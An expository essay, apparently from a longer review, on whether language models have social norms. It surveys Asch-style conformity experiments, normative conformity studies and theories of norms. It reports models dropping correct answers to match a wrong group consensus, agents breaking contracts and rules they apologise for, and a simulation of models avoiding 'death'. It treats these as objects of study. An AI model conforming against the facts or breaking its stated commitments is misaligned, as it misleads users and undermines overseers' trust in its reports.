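In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted this experiment for four small open-weight models. Of the factual questions, they kept only those a model answered correctly on its own. They then presented each question in a conversation where up to nine earlier participants had all given the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in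 Cambridge, but switched to King's College after the others chose it.

Models conformed more when they were less confident in their original answers and when more of the other participants agreed with each other. Across 57 subjects, Llama 3 tended to conform more where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78). Its accuracy barely fell when the other participants gave a variety of wrong answers, so the conversational format can't explain the effect.

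Newer models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports conformity in every model tested, although the models almost never adopted an answer far from their own. Five other participants often had as much influence as ten.

This behaviour is regular, but it isn't a norm under Anagnou and Salge's definition. The researchers wrote the other participants' lines in advance, so those participants could not react to the model's answer or do anything to the model. Asch's volunteers, by contrast, sat in a room with people who could judge them.

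### Information or acceptance

People may conform because they think others know something, which psychologists call informational conformity, or because they want others to accept them, which they call normative conformity. The difference matters here because a group can enforce a norm by withholding acceptance. Zhu and colleagues could not separate the two, because other people's answers are reasonable evidence for a model that is unsure of a fact.

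In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a question with no correct answer. A group of 20 had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other members preferred the other. They then varied a sentence about the situation and recorded how often the model voted with those members.

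| What the researchers told the model | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot was named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote would count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The others were regular colleagues, not people it would never work with again | 4 of 6 |
| The others had studied the room's wall colour and lighting | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes concern how others might treat the model, and the last concerns what those others know. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to none of the changes.

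Most of these models therefore acted as if other people's opinion of them mattered. The evidence comes from a narrow set of prompts, however. Bito and colleagues ran each version 120 times, but five of the six models were set to give almost no random variation, so the repetitions add little evidence, and more questions would have added more.

The researchers also examined the internal state of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. In the earlier layers, the sentence about a named ballot and the sentence about extra information changed that state in different directions. The model may have separate mechanisms for the two kinds of conformity, but two sentences with different meanings would probably have different internal effects even without separate mechanisms.

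### Inheritance from human text

These models most likely learned to conform from human writing, which is full of people worrying about embarrassment, reputation and disagreement. A model that learns to predict such writing also learns how people behave. Nobody selected the models for fitting in with a group, and the models never agreed to fit in. Learning from human writing is therefore a third way for agents to acquire norm-like behaviour, besides selection and deliberate choice.

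Anagnou and Salge introduce two terms for what models inherit:

- An **emulated stake** is something a model acts as if it cares about because of its training, such as agreeing with the group. The points in the naming game are a different kind of stake, because they come from the instructions and disappear with them.
- An **emulated regularity** is a pattern that a model reproduces from a community that once maintained it, although the agents that now display it have never maintained it among themselves.

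A child might also copy a custom that adults no longer enforce, but the child belongs to the community that once enforced it and could do so again.

Selection plays some part in inheritance, since training keeps whatever helps a model predict text. On Millikan's theory, the proper function of a pre-trained model's conformity would then be to predict what people write. In people, the function of conformity may be to learn from others or avoid punishment. A model can therefore conform even when it has nothing to learn from others and faces no punishment.

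The evidence for emulated stakes is uneven. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches them to follow requests. Anagnou and Salge infer that the tendency to conform comes from the earlier training on human text. But a model that sees the same answer several times in a row may just be continuing the pattern. Conformity fell when the researchers replaced the repeated answers with a short summary, so repetition probably explains some of the conformity. Repetition can't easily explain why models conformed more when the participants spoke in natural sentences instead of giving bare answers. The fruit experiment avoids this problem because the named and secret ballots came with the same number of opposing opinions.

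Anagnou and Salge also cite a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, who told agents only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, GPT-4o and several other models completed it 33% of the time. Text about death is mostly negative, so a model trained on it may avoid death without anything like an animal's survival instinct.

To learn whether such stakes can support norms, researchers could put models in a group whose other members can give real rewards or penalties for disagreement, rather than points, and then run the three tests. They could also replay the logs of deployed agents after cutting some of the connections between them. Either way, they would need to measure what agents do, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

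### Is fine-tuning social maintenance?

Developers fine-tune many models by rewarding answers people prefer. Rewarding conformity is a form of social maintenance, so a model's politeness might seem to be a norm that its raters maintain.

Anagnou and Salge accept that fine-tuning is a special kind of social maintenance. A dog already wants the treat its trainer gives it, but a developer has to give the model a stake in the reward as well as the reward itself. The reward stops when training ends, and the politeness that remains is an emulated regularity. Other agents can maintain that politeness again only if the deployed model responds to how they treat it.

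They may concede too much, because their definition requires influence in both directions and a model in training can do very little to the people who rate it. Fine-tuning seems closer to breeding or teaching than to a norm among members of a group. Training several agents together is different if they can punish one another, as Köster and colleagues' agents could with their beams.

The boundary between training and use could also disappear. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose chatbots that keep learning from their users' approval and disapproval, including that directed at other users. A community could then maintain a chatbot's behaviour for as long as it used the chatbot. It could also teach the chatbot to behave badly, as a group of users did in 2016 by training a chatbot called Tay to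 make offensive remarks.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that machines have norms:

1. Agents have a norm only if they can reward or punish one another.
2. Nobody can reward or punish an agent unless something matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to a machine in its own right.
4. Therefore, machines have no norms among themselves.

Anagnou and Salge accept something close to the third premise. Language models have no bodies to keep alive and no stake in their own continuation, so anything they seem to care about comes from instructions or training.

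But the argument uses "matters" in two ways. In the first sense, something matters to an agent whenever the agent changes its behaviour to protect it. The third premise is then false, since an agent told to collect points will often change its behaviour to avoid losing them. In the second sense, something matters only when the agent feels that it does, and the behavioural definition then gives us no reason to accept the second premise. The sceptic could say that norms require feeling, but then we could not say whether fish have norms until we knew what fish feel. The fact that a machine's stakes come from elsewhere doesn't support the argument either, because people inherit many of their stakes from evolution and upbringing, and others can still use those stakes to enforce norms.

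Some accounts of norms support the sceptic's conclusion in particular cases without the third premise. Bicchieri requires agents to expect that others think they ought to comply. When researchers asked models about the naming game, the answers described a game with one partner, so the models probably had no such expectations about a wider group. Tomasello argues that norms arise from joint goals, but each of these agents was instructed to maximise its own score. On either account, the names would be conventions at most.

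These verdicts depend on how the agents represent their situation, and other machines might meet the requirements. Agents that debate a catch limit and vote for it come closer, especially if what they say about their obligations guides what they do. But agents break contracts easily, which is a reason to doubt that their statements guide their actions.

The first premise is also open to question. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is not a norm because they don't demand it of others, as they do with queuing. Communities often back up such demands with sanctions, though a rule that nobody ever needed to enforce would still be a norm. By this definition, a regularity among machines is a norm only if the machines demand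 that others follow it. The agents in the naming game could not make such demands because they had no way to talk.

### Norms without rewards

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) explain norms without assuming that anyone pursues rewards. They model people as something like language models, which decide what to do by predicting how a person like them would act in a situation like this one. Their account has three parts:

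1. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, as Millikan proposed.
2. A sanction is a remark or action that conveys approval or disapproval. A group's conventions determine which remarks and actions count.
3. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern must be common among strangers, not just within a family or a group of friends.

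Let p(a | o, m) be the probability that an agent does *a* after observing *o*, given its memories *m*. Now add a memory of someone disapproving when another person did *a*, and call the new set of memories *m′*. The agent is sensitive to the sanction if

**p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m).**

Suppose an agent interrupts speakers 40% of the time, but only 15% of the time after reading that someone criticised another agent for interrupting. The agent meets the condition even though nobody has punished it. In this way, gossip can spread a norm to people who have never broken it.

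A language model with a record of past events can easily meet this condition, so on this account the sceptical argument's first premise is false. Leibo and colleagues grant that a theory with rewards could describe the same facts, but they think theirs is simpler because nobody has to decide how much each reward is worth. Their account also differs less from the behavioural definition than it seems to, because an agent that consistently avoids what others disapprove of acts as if their approval matters, which is enough for an emulated stake.

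The two accounts differ on the naming game. Agents that fail to match lose points, but nobody expresses disapproval, so for Leibo and colleagues the shared name is a convention, not a norm. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that machines might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or a network. If agents learned from one another to cut off any agent that sent false reports, even one they had never dealt with, honest reporting would be a norm among them.

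### Would a ban on killing count?

The third test requires that similar groups could have reached different outcomes, so it would exclude even an obvious norm if every society were bound to adopt it. Suppose every society, however often we reran history, came to forbid its members to kill one another and punished those who did. The ban would pass the first two tests but fail the third, so it would count as social scaffolding rather than a norm.

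The part of the ban on killing that all societies share would fail Anagnou and Salge's test. They could rightly reply that each society's detailed rule is one of several, since societies disagree about duels, self-defence and whom the ban protects, but the shared part would still fail. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including killing, wouldn't help, because Anagnou and Salge count only outcomes that groups actually reach from similar starting points.

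Other accounts avoid the problem. Andrews and colleagues allow a norm to apply to a whole species. Leibo and colleagues allow a behaviour to be normative without being conventional. Their example is skilful woodworking. People praise it, but woodworkers copy it partly because it produces sturdier things.

The third test is meant to exclude cases like the race for speed, but we could exclude them instead by requiring that social maintenance involve a reaction to the deviation itself. A killer suffers because other people react to the killing. A slow trading firm loses money because its rivals are fast, but they are not penalising it for being slow and would trade the same way if it were fast too. In the naming game, the scoring program deducts points and the partner does not react. Under this requirement, the ban on killing is a norm, the race is not, and a shared name is a convention in groups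 of any size.

Rerunning the system still helps show how to change an outcome. If groups settle on different names, a few committed agents at the start may be enough to change the result. If every group settles on the same name, someone will probably have to change the model or the rules, as the proposed auctions would do for trading.
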